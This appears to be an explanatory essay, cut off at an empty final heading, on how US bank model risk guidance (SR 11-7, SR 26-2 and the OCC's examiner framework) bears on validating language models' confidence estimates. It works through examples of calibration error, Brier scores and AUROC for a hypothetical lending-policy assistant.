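# Bank model risk management and the confidence estimates of deployed language models

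## What bank supervisors ask of a model, and what a language model's confidence is

Model risk management is the set of practices a bank uses to limit the harm from wrong or misused quantitative models. Banks use these models to price loans, value investments, detect fraud and decide how much capital to hold. Supervisors want someone other than a model's builder to check whether the bank should rely on its output. US supervisors set out these practices at length in 2011 and issued a shorter replacement in April 2026.

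Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly produce text, but they can also produce a confidence estimate, a number that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Software can act on this number, for instance by showing a user only the answers whose estimate is above a threshold. Whoever sets that threshold relies on the estimate much as a lender relies on a credit model, and has the same problem of finding out whether it is reliable enough for that use.

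### A loan model and how it goes wrong

Some bank models estimate the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, calls these probabilities "the crucial determinants for pricing and granting credit". Suppose a bank lends $10,000 for a year to each of 1,000 borrowers. The model puts every borrower's PD at 2%, and the bank expects to lose 40% of a loan when its borrower defaults. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8% of the money lent, so the bank adds 0.8 percentage points to its interest rate. On $10 million of loans, that brings in about $80,000. If 4% of the borrowers default, the bank loses $160,000, twice what it charged to cover defaults.

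That shortfall is an example of model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks, described model risk as "the potential for damage when models play a material role" in a bank's decisions. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) attributes it to errors in a model's theory, data, arithmetic or code, and to misuse of a sound model. For example, if the developers fitted the PD model to salaried borrowers and the bank then uses it to price loans to the self-employed, the 2% may be far off even though every calculation is correct.

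The Federal Reserve issued that text as SR 11-7 ("the 2011 guidance"). On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ("the 2026 guidance"). The 2026 guidance is shorter and much softer in tone, but its central practices are the same.

### What the supervisors ask for

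A bank may run hundreds of models and cannot examine them all with equal care, so it first has to estimate how risky each one is. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies divide this risk into inherent risk and materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs, and the gaps in its data. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, which the bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the output is for, and a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks is considered riskier than one that does neither.

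Separating inherent risk from materiality is useful because a model can be high in one and low in the other. A simple probability-of-default formula used for $10 billion of mortgages has little inherent risk but is highly material, while an intricate model that nobody consults is the reverse. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it can limit its work to identifying the model, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. The agencies also ask banks to assess the combined risk of their models, since models that share a faulty data source will fail together.

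The next step is validation, which assesses whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It normally happens before first use. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, the 2026 guidance suggests telling the people affected about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as a cap on use or closer monitoring. Both texts divide validation into three parts.

To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers check whether a model's design, assumptions and data justify its use. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) gives a practitioner's view of this work for credit models. Reviewers look for missing income data, credit scores outside the possible range, and inputs that move the estimate in an implausible direction. For example, higher income should generally go with better credit, so a model that shows the opposite needs an explanation. Reviewers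 can raise all of these problems before any loan has defaulted. According to the 2026 guidance, studying the theory may be less practical for some models than using interpretability measures (tools that show which inputs drive an output) or comparing the model with others.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For the PD model, the bank counts how many borrowers given a 2% probability of default went on to default. The best-known form is back-testing, which the Federal Reserve and OCC said in 2011 must use outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Good results on data set aside during development are not a substitute for back-testing.

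Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks while the model is in use, because customers, products and markets change. Under the 2011 guidance, it also covers overrides, where staff use their own judgement instead of the model's output. If loan officers often overrule the PD model and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

None of this achieves much if the people who find a fault cannot get it fixed. The agencies therefore ask for effective challenge, which is critical review by people who can get a model changed. Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 guidance has nearly the same criteria: expertise, independence and organisational standing. A skilled reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch does not meet them, nor does an independent reviewer whom the lending division can ignore.

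In 2011 the agencies wanted a bank to keep an inventory of the models it used, with each entry giving the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the model should remain valid. Documentation had to let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it operates and where its limits are. By 2026 the agencies were content with enough information to understand the risks, and they described a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice.

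### How binding the guidance is

Both texts are guidance without the force of regulation, but they differ in how demanding they are. The 2011 text uses "should" throughout. Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was addressed to all the banking organisations the Board supervised, with allowance for size and complexity, and called for a review of each model at least once a year. The FDIC adopted the text in 2017. Some banks seem to have read it as a set of rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the replacement, cites a 2025 notice in which the OCC had to explain that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually.

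In 2026 the agencies clarified that their new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to matter most to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance replaces the fixed annual review with a review schedule that depends on the model and its purpose.

Under one footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner cannot fault a bank merely for having no model inventory, but can act on an unsafe practice if the bank misprices its loans for years because nobody compared forecast defaults with actual ones, and the losses endanger it.

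The 2026 guidance also excludes generative AI, including language models. A bank that uses a language model can still draw on the practices as methods, but they merit its attention only if they work.

### Three ways to get a confidence estimate

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. An answer therefore leaves behind a trail of probabilities, and these give the first kind of confidence estimate. Their product is the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, correct for length by taking the geometric mean. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T,

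$$c_{\text{tok}} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71.

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, so the probability it assigns to an answer is not the probability that the answer is true. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason that raw token probabilities are often unreliable and bunch together at one end of the scale. The probability also depends on wording. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, point out that "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" are the same answer, yet the model splits its probability between them.

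The text before an answer also strongly affects its confidence score. Kim and Kang took five open models and four sets of questions, and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, although accuracy was unchanged. In the mathematics study, token probabilities combined over a model's whole chain of reasoning still separated right answers from wrong ones. But a deployer (the organisation that uses a model) may never see these probabilities, because providers (the companies that make the models) often do not pass them on to customers.

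A second approach is to ask the same question repeatedly. The software can pick tokens partly at random, so ten attempts may produce several different answers. If seven agree, the confidence estimate is 0.7. This requires a definition of agreement, and Yang and colleagues describe methods that group samples by meaning, so that the two sentences about Kigali count as the same answer. They estimate that some such methods add 2 to 20 times the computation of an ordinary query, or more. Agreement measures only how stable an answer is, so a model that has learned an outdated rule may repeat it ten times out of ten and get a confidence estimate of 1.0.

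The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for a number. One prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) is "Provide the confidence that your answer is correct", with the reply limited to a number between 0.0 and 1.0. That number is the model's stated confidence, and getting it requires no access to the model's internals. But the model generates "0.9" in the same way as any other text, and only training can make that figure correspond to being right nine times in ten. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training with a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Without such training, the number can be uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, gave near-maximum confidence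 more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage, whether or not they were correct.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers to the five models, all of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and asked only for their confidence. On average, the models assigned a correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. On one set of trivia questions, rewriting a correct answer in its standard form raised confidence by 0.114, so phrasing could affect these models' confidence more than whether the answer was correct.

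None of the three approaches is simply the best. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues for token probabilities because they come directly from the distribution the model has learned, so nobody has to trust the model's report about itself. This is true, but the distribution is over text, and the bank wants to know whether an answer is correct. Some experiments favor stated numbers, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes can be better calibrated than token probabilities for models that developers have tuned on human feedback. Kim and Kang found that changing only the text before the answer changed which of these two methods did better in 8 of their 20 pairings of model and question set. Their advice to check a confidence score under the prompt in which it will be used seems sound.

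Researchers also combine the approaches. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one version in which the model starts to write its confidence, "0.", and the researchers read the probability of each of the ten possible next digits. They treat each digit as the middle of its range and average these values, weighted by probability. If the model gives probability 0.8 to a 9 and 0.2 to an 8, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93. In another version, they sample several answers, keep the most common one and average the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer.

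### An assistant for lending policy

Suppose a bank gives its branch staff an assistant that runs on an outside provider's language model. A loan officer asks whether the lending policy allows her to count as income the rent from a flat that the applicant bought three months ago. The assistant drafts an answer from the policy documents and states its confidence. If the confidence is 0.90 or more, the software releases the answer to the officer. Otherwise, it sends the question to a person in the credit policy team.

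The bank uses stated confidence because the provider does not share token probabilities and repeated sampling would multiply the bill. If the software lets a wrong answer through, the bank may make a loan that the policy forbids or refuse one that it allows. Holding back a right answer takes some of an expert's time.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether the 0.90 rule works depends on the calibration and discrimination of the model's confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy at every level, so 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

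Suppose the credit policy team marks 200 of the assistant's answers. The assistant gave 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of those were right. It gave the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 were right. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

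$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The upper bin has a gap of 0.10 and the lower has none, so the error is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

The average covers all 200 answers, but the loan officers see only the 100 that the software released. Twenty of those are wrong, whereas a confidence of 0.9 implies ten.

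The Brier score works on single answers. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c_i* and the result *y_i*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. At 0.9, the 80 right answers contribute 0.01 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 17. At 0.6, the 60 right answers contribute 0.16 each and the 40 wrong ones 0.36 each, for a total of 24. The score is the average over all 200 answers, which is 41/200, or 0.205.

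If the assistant had stated a confidence of 0.70 for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, because 140 of the 200 answers, or 70%, were right. But its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to release. ECE does not measure this. A common measure that does is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. The table compares it with three other ways the assistant might have scored the same 200 answers.

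| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Released at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (80 of 100 right) and 0.6 (60 of 100 right) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 | 100 answers, 20 wrong |
| The same, with 0.9 corrected to 0.8 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 | none |
| Always 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.95 on every right answer, 0.91 on every wrong one | 0.24 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 200 answers, 60 wrong |

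Correcting the scale, as in the second row, makes the stated confidence match the actual accuracy but doesn't change the order of the answers. The bank can then see that no group of the assistant's answers is 90% reliable, so its rule releases none of them. The last row has the opposite problem. The ranking is perfect, but the rule releases every error because the wrong answers also score above 0.90.

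The Brier score combines the two properties, but they can be separated. When all the answers in a group share one confidence value, the score equals the variance of the results, minus the spread in accuracy between groups, plus the squared calibration gap. In the first row that is 0.210 − 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.205. The constant has no spread and no calibration gap, so its score is 0.210. The original assistant scores only 0.005 better, so a bank that looked at the Brier score alone could easily miss how different the two are in use.

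In his chapter on default probabilities in *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), Tasche writes that "Checking discriminatory power and checking calibration are different tasks". The *Studies* are working papers from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors. Calibration concerns the level of the estimates, such as whether 2% of the borrowers given a 2% default probability do default. Discriminatory power is how well the ratings separate borrowers who will default from those who won't. If every grade carries the same default probability, the ratings have no discriminatory power. Tasche also warns against reading the Brier score as a measure of calibration.

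A bank can also use a constant estimate. If its borrowers default at 2% overall, it can rate every one of them at 2% and cover its losses for a while, but it will charge its safest customers too much and its riskiest too little. If a competitor can tell them apart, the safe customers leave, the default rate among those who stay rises, and 2% is no longer correct even as an average.

Tasche treats ranking as secondary. In his 2006 chapter, he argues that borrowers should ultimately be ordered by their PDs, so a bank that has found the true PD for each grade also has the correct order. This is true for the bank's existing grades, but those grades may be too coarse to be useful. For example, a system with a single grade can pass the calibration test even though it doesn't rank borrowers at all.

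The two fields use a common measure. Credit analysts often report AUROC as the accuracy ratio, which is 2 × AUROC − 1. The Basel Committee paper gives the ratio's usual range as 50% to 80%, with the caution that it depends heavily on the mix of borrowers. The assistant in the first row of the table would have an accuracy ratio of about 24%.

Whether the level or the ranking matters more depends on what the bank does with the number. A PD that sets a loan price needs the right level, because the bank multiplies it by an amount of money. If the credit policy team had time to review a fixed 50 answers a day, it could take the 50 with the lowest confidence, and only the ranking would matter. The assistant's rule needs both because its threshold is a fixed number. Answers given a confidence of 0.90 have to be right 90% of the time, and the wrong answers have to fall below the threshold. In the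 last row of the table, a threshold of 0.93 would have released all 140 right answers and none of the wrong ones, but the bank could know that only after someone had marked the answers.

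## Whether a language model counts as a model

Under the 2011 guidance, much depended on whether a new tool was a model, because models needed validation before use. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies still defines a model, as a complex quantitative method that applies theories from statistics, economics or finance and turns input data into "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it.

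The revised definition is narrower than the 2011 one. The law firm memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) compares the two. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", and it also covered mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions. It allowed wholly qualitative inputs, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output was quantitative.

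A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, so language models fall outside the guidance however it defines a model. The definition still matters because it describes the kind of output that supervisors had in mind when they asked for validation. A bank that has to choose its own controls needs to know whether its language model produces such output.

### Three uses of one assistant

Suppose the bank's staff also use the lending-policy assistant to draft letters to applicants and to grade applicants as low, medium or high risk based on their accounts. The assistant still produces the confidence estimate that determines whether the software releases an answer about lending policy.

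The language model is a complex quantitative method. The definition gives no measure of complexity, but a system that does arithmetic on billions of learned numbers to produce each word is complex by any sensible measure.

The clause about theories is less straightforward. Training a language model to predict text is statistical estimation, but the theory is about language, and nobody has fitted the assistant to records of defaults, as the developers of a PD model would. The definition doesn't require the theory to be about the quantity being estimated, so the assistant probably satisfies the clause. A reviewer should take this mismatch more seriously than a lawyer would, because it is a good reason to doubt the grades.

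The clause about quantitative estimates separates the three uses. A letter that lists an applicant's missing documents doesn't estimate anything. Under the 2011 guidance, every model had a reporting component, which turned estimates into useful business information. It seems strained to include the letter by treating it as the report and the token probabilities as the estimates, because token probabilities estimate which word comes next, and the bank has no interest in that. The same argument would also make a phone's predictive keyboard a model.

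The borrower grade is harder to classify. "Medium risk" is a phrase, and if the loan officer reads it as a passing comment, it is hardly a quantitative estimate. But if the bank assigns a probability of default to each grade, say 2% for medium and 4% for high, then changing the grade from medium to high raises the charge for expected losses on a $10,000 loan from $80 to $160, assuming a 40% loss on default. The same software wrote the letter, but here the bank makes a different request and uses the reply differently.

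The confidence estimate fits this clause best because it is already a number. Like a PD, it gives the probability of an event in a single case, and someone can later check whether the event happened.

How well the estimate meets the clause about theories depends on how the number is produced. Repeated sampling uses standard statistics to estimate a frequency, although this is how often the model gives an answer, not how often that answer is true. Token probabilities come from a distribution that the developers fitted to data. Stated confidence fits the clause least well, because without special training no theory connects the "0.9" that a model writes with how often it is right. A strict reader might conclude that stated confidence is just text that looks like a number, but that reading would perversely let a bank avoid the definition by choosing the method with the least theoretical basis.

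### Separating the score from the generator

The main objection to treating the confidence estimate as a model is that a bank can't separate it from the language model. The same network produces both the answer and the estimate, so both may change if the provider updates the network or the bank rewrites the prompt. Kim and Kang's experiments showed that the preceding text alone can change a score severalfold. On this view, a bank can't validate the score without validating the language model, which many bankers call impossible.

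The objection can also be based on the definition of a model. If the bank separates the confidence estimate from the generator, the sampling method is only a count, such as seven out of ten, and the token method is only a geometric mean. Both can be calculated in a spreadsheet cell, so they look like the simple arithmetic that the agencies left out of the definition. If the bank includes the generator, the method is complex again, but it is now generative AI, which the footnote excludes.

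This is probably right as a reading of the guidance, but it is a much less convincing reason not to test the score. The definition covers a whole "method, system, or approach", and bank models often depend on parts that the bank did not build. A probability-of-default model may use a credit score from an outside bureau that keeps its formula secret. The bank can still record which version of the score it uses and compare the predicted probabilities with actual defaults. It can also still test a confidence estimate, together with a particular generator and prompt. The results may no longer hold once either of those changes, which makes testing more expensive, perhaps much more so if the provider updates often.

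The part of the system that corrects the assistant's stated confidence can be assessed separately. In the example of 200 marked answers, the assistant was right 80% of the time when it stated a confidence of 0.9. Suppose the bank corrects the stated confidence with a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for probabilities, that also takes into account the type of question. The regression is not generative, and its output is a quantitative estimate. The bank could reasonably treat it as a model under the 2026 guidance, even though its input comes from an excluded system. Whether one small regression is "complex" is open to argument, but a table that only replaces 0.9 with 0.8 almost certainly isn't.

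### The exclusion and the reason for it

The one reason the agencies give in their footnote for excluding generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC (2026) repeated the phrase in its April 17 news release. Neither text describes these systems as low-risk or as falling outside the definition of a model. The footnote would have been unnecessary if no language model could meet that definition, although the agencies may simply have wanted to settle an argument.

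The guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it covers a neural network that the bank has trained on its past loans to grade borrowers. Because of the exclusion, it doesn't cover a language model that produces the same grades from a prompt, even though the bank probably knows less about how that model arrives at them. The language model's novelty is a poor reason to treat the two systems differently when they do the same job, though it is a fair reason not to write detailed rules.

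The same footnote leaves the choice of controls for excluded systems to each bank's own risk management and governance practices. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that generative AI is still subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to any bank. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, calls the footnote a challenge to adapt faster than regulators can write rules. *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body, describes many of the core principles of model risk management as "a good starting point" for these systems.

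A bank may have to explain its choices to an examiner without an agreed standard to cite. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

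According to the OCC's April release, the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether they have issued it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The covering bulletin, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the US government's new official name for all AI, which the OCC takes from an executive order. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. According to an OCC footnote, the official term covers the technologies that the law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It therefore includes simple tools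 such as a chatbot that tidies up emails. The OCC discloses in another footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of such tools and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The examiner framework places no duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will surely still read it. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarised it for clients within nine days, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and noted that it gives insight into what examiners may consider.

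The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, since the 2026 guidance already covers the rest. Its sixteen components range from privacy and cybersecurity to testing and internal audit. Under the framework, an examiner should ask how AI adds to the risks a bank already manages, such as credit losses or breaches of consumer law, rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk.

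The framework mostly avoids the question of what a model is. A bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, the amount of human oversight, and the "transfer of agency", roughly how far the system acts in place of a person. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The 2026 definition would nearly reverse this order, since it excludes deterministic rules and favours complexity.

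Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, how well anyone can explain the output, and which other systems depend on it. The OCC also gives an example of how to sort uses into risk tiers. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential harm grows, with more independent validation and more direct human oversight for the most consequential uses.

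The framework has two forms of human oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene in practice. For the lending-policy assistant, answers with a confidence estimate below 0.90 go to the credit policy team for human-in-the-loop review, and the others go straight to the loan officer. She reads them, but she is poorly placed to catch a mistake because she asked the question without knowing the answer.

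This affects how the bank should classify the assistant. Describing it as a tool with human review is accurate for only 100 of the 200 marked answers in the earlier example. The other 100 went out without expert review, and 20 of them were wrong. An overconfident score reduces oversight without anyone deciding to reduce it. Under the OCC's criteria, the score therefore deserves separate attention, whether or not it is a model.

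According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC says only that certain model risk management principles "may be instructive" for the development, use, validation, governance and monitoring of AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of that work to the consequences of the use, how quickly the system changes, its potential to give different outputs for the same input, and its reliance on outside providers. This endorsement is weak, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that validation has nothing to offer a bank that uses generative AI.

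### Scope in the UK, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors in other countries define a model differently. Since May 17, 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement's definition resembles the 2011 American one but also allows qualitative output, so a drafting assistant could count as a model in the UK even though it does not meet the American definition.

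Canada's definition is broader still. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model expressly mentions AI and machine-learning methods and refers to processing data to generate "results", which it does not require to be numbers.

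In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for consultation. Their scope depends on whether a financial institution uses AI, including generative AI and AI agents, not on whether the system meets a definition of a model.

The status of the letter and the borrower grade could therefore change from one country to another. The status of the confidence estimate would vary much less. The bank uses this number in a decision, so it fits the British and Canadian definitions easily, and the Singapore proposal would cover it as part of an AI system. The United States is the exception because of the footnote.

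### The dispute over Copilot

American banks had to decide how to classify these tools well before the agencies excluded them. Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant that runs on OpenAI's language models, was the test case. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 column in the trade publication Risk.net, says that most banks classed Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools, which let the banks skip validation.

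There is a respectable case for this. Staff mostly ask Copilot for text, such as a meeting summary or a first draft of an email, and the 2011 definition required a quantitative output. The person who asked can usually tell whether the summary is good. Also, according to the first American Banker article, criminals are probably already using AI against banks, so a bank that holds back its own defensive tools for a lengthy validation may end up less safe.

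The banks' classification is weak because it applies to a product, whereas the definition of a model depends on the product's output. An employee who has Copilot for emails can also paste in a borrower's accounts and ask for a risk grade. "Productivity tool" would still describe the software correctly, but not this use of it. The label doesn't prevent such uses, though a bank could forbid them and check that staff comply.

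The head of AI at one large global bank made a stronger claim to Risk.net: "You cannot validate a foundation model." This person added that Copilot should not go through validation at all. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which developers build many applications. The best argument for the claim is that validation checks whether a model performs as expected, and nobody can list what to expect from a system that will answer any question. The first American Banker article calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for such tools, because providers keep updating them and users keep finding new uses for them.

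Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller from 2021 to February 2025, makes a more careful argument in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Banks govern models, software and outside services under separate sets of rules, and ChatGPT has features of all three. Like a model, it calculates outputs from inputs; like software, it carries out tasks; and like an outside service, it comes from a vendor. Hsu argues that a bank that governs it under only one set of rules will overlook the risks covered by the other two. Even applying all three may miss what is new about the technology. Hsu compares this with the years before the 2008 crisis, when regulators and investors treated very different securities as equally safe because all had AAA ratings.

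Hsu also writes that banks cannot apply standard validation techniques to AI models and should instead use "evals", sets of tests that measure things such as error rates and false statements. He says validation and evals are as different as baseball and golf. That may be fair for drafting letters, where good performance is hard to define, but it is less persuasive for a confidence estimate. The obvious eval there is to mark a sample of answers and compare the share that are right with the stated confidence, which is what a bank does when it compares PDs with defaults.

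The American Banker article also sets a higher standard than supervisors do. It suggests that a bank can validate a credit model because it can fully understand the model's behaviour in advance. Few credit models would meet that standard, and the 2026 guidance doesn't require it. The agencies accept that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and they want the bank to find out where the limits are. The AI head is probably right that no bank can establish that a foundation model is reliable for every purpose, but establishing whether one application is reliable for one purpose is a much smaller task.

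According to the Risk.net column, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative AI by default, including assistants such as Copilot, while the 2011 guidance was still in force. Banks can therefore put such tools through a validation process. The column reports no results from either bank, so it doesn't show whether validation found faults that ordinary testing would have missed.

In a *Journal of Operational Risk* paper described in the column, Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, proposes that banks formally classify both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. He argues that this classification brings them into an existing process that identifies their weaknesses, whereas a tool outside that process may never get such a review. Sharma says the recommendation is based on testing, but he has withheld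 the results for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can't judge how much validation achieved.

Sharma told Risk.net that foundation models are "difficult to validate in the traditional sense", and he concedes that validation can't be as exhaustive for generative AI as for a deterministic model. These concessions make his proposal for applications more convincing than his proposal for the underlying system, because it is unclear what a validator could conclude about that system.

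Sharma would add two controls that matter for confidence estimates. The first is a library of approved and validated prompts. Since a score depends so heavily on the surrounding text, fixing the prompt would at least keep the conditions of use close to the conditions of the test, though the bank still couldn't fix the questions that loan officers type in. The second is human review, which he calls the most important safeguard against false statements. This is hard to reconcile with the lending-policy assistant, because the bank uses the confidence estimate to decide which answers don't need an expert. Reviewing every answer would leave little need for the score, while reviewing only the answers below 0.90 would miss any false statement that scored higher.

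## Intended use, and a system that has no single use

A bank validates a model for a stated purpose, because the same output can be reliable for one job and misleading for another. The PD model in the earlier example estimates the chance of default within one year. Suppose its 2% estimate is right, and the bank uses it to price five-year loans. If the risk stays at 2% a year, 9.6% of the borrowers (1 − 0.98⁵) will default before their loans end. That is nearly five times the rate the bank used to set the price, so it loses money even though the model's estimate was correct.

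In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. They say good development starts with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, methods and tests. When a bank extends a model to a new use, they suggest further analyzing that use and its limitations and reviewing the existing controls.

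The OCC's examiner framework has a similar idea for AI. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, and when a person has to review its work or suspend the system. This document is short for a PD model but much harder to write for a language model, which will attempt almost anything a user types.

### The argument from generality

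This difficulty leads to an argument against validating a language model's confidence at all:

1. Validation shows that a model is reliable only for the uses that someone tested.
2. Nobody can list the uses of a general language model in advance.
3. Good calibration on one task does not carry over to another.
4. So no single validation can cover the model's confidence estimates.

It is a more precise version of the bank AI head's remark that nobody can validate a foundation model, and it is harder to dismiss.

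Every model is used on cases it wasn't tested on, though. Banks always apply a probability-of-default model to new borrowers, and validators accept this because next year's applicants mostly resemble last year's. Untested uses are a serious objection to a language model only if they differ from the tested ones in ways that affect its confidence estimates.

Nobody can list every use of a general model. The OCC (2026) gives this as one reason to keep updating its framework, since banks keep deploying AI "across new use cases not previously contemplated". But a bank can list the uses it permits, and it needs to validate only those. Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim about calibration, which researchers can test.

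### How a mix of tasks can hide errors

Suppose the lending-policy assistant gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. The bank tests it on 1,000 questions from branch staff. Of these, 800 are policy lookups, such as whether rent counts as income, and 200 are calculations, such as an applicant's debt payments as a share of income.

| | Lookups | Calculations | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 66% | |
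| Right answers in the test (800 and 200) | 768 | 132 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Right answers at an even mix (500 and 500) | 480 | 330 | 810 of 1,000 |

In the test, the assistant is right 90% of the time and its calibration error is zero. If staff later ask for as many calculations as lookups, accuracy falls to 81%, even though the model, the prompt and the policy documents have not changed. The software then releases 190 wrong answers per thousand, up from 100.

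If *w* is the share of lookups, accuracy is 0.96*w* + 0.66(1 − *w*), which equals 0.90 only when *w* is 0.8. Matta, Naphade and Zou write more generally in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration "depends on the evaluation distribution", meaning the mix of questions in the test. Confidence stays calibrated under every mix only if it matches accuracy within each type of question. Here that would require confidence of 0.96 for lookups and 0.66 for calculations.

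A constant confidence of 0.90 resembles what some real models report. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on one classification task and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. A forum post, *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, describes a small test in which GPT-4o was the best-calibrated model because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy.

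### Calibration across different tasks

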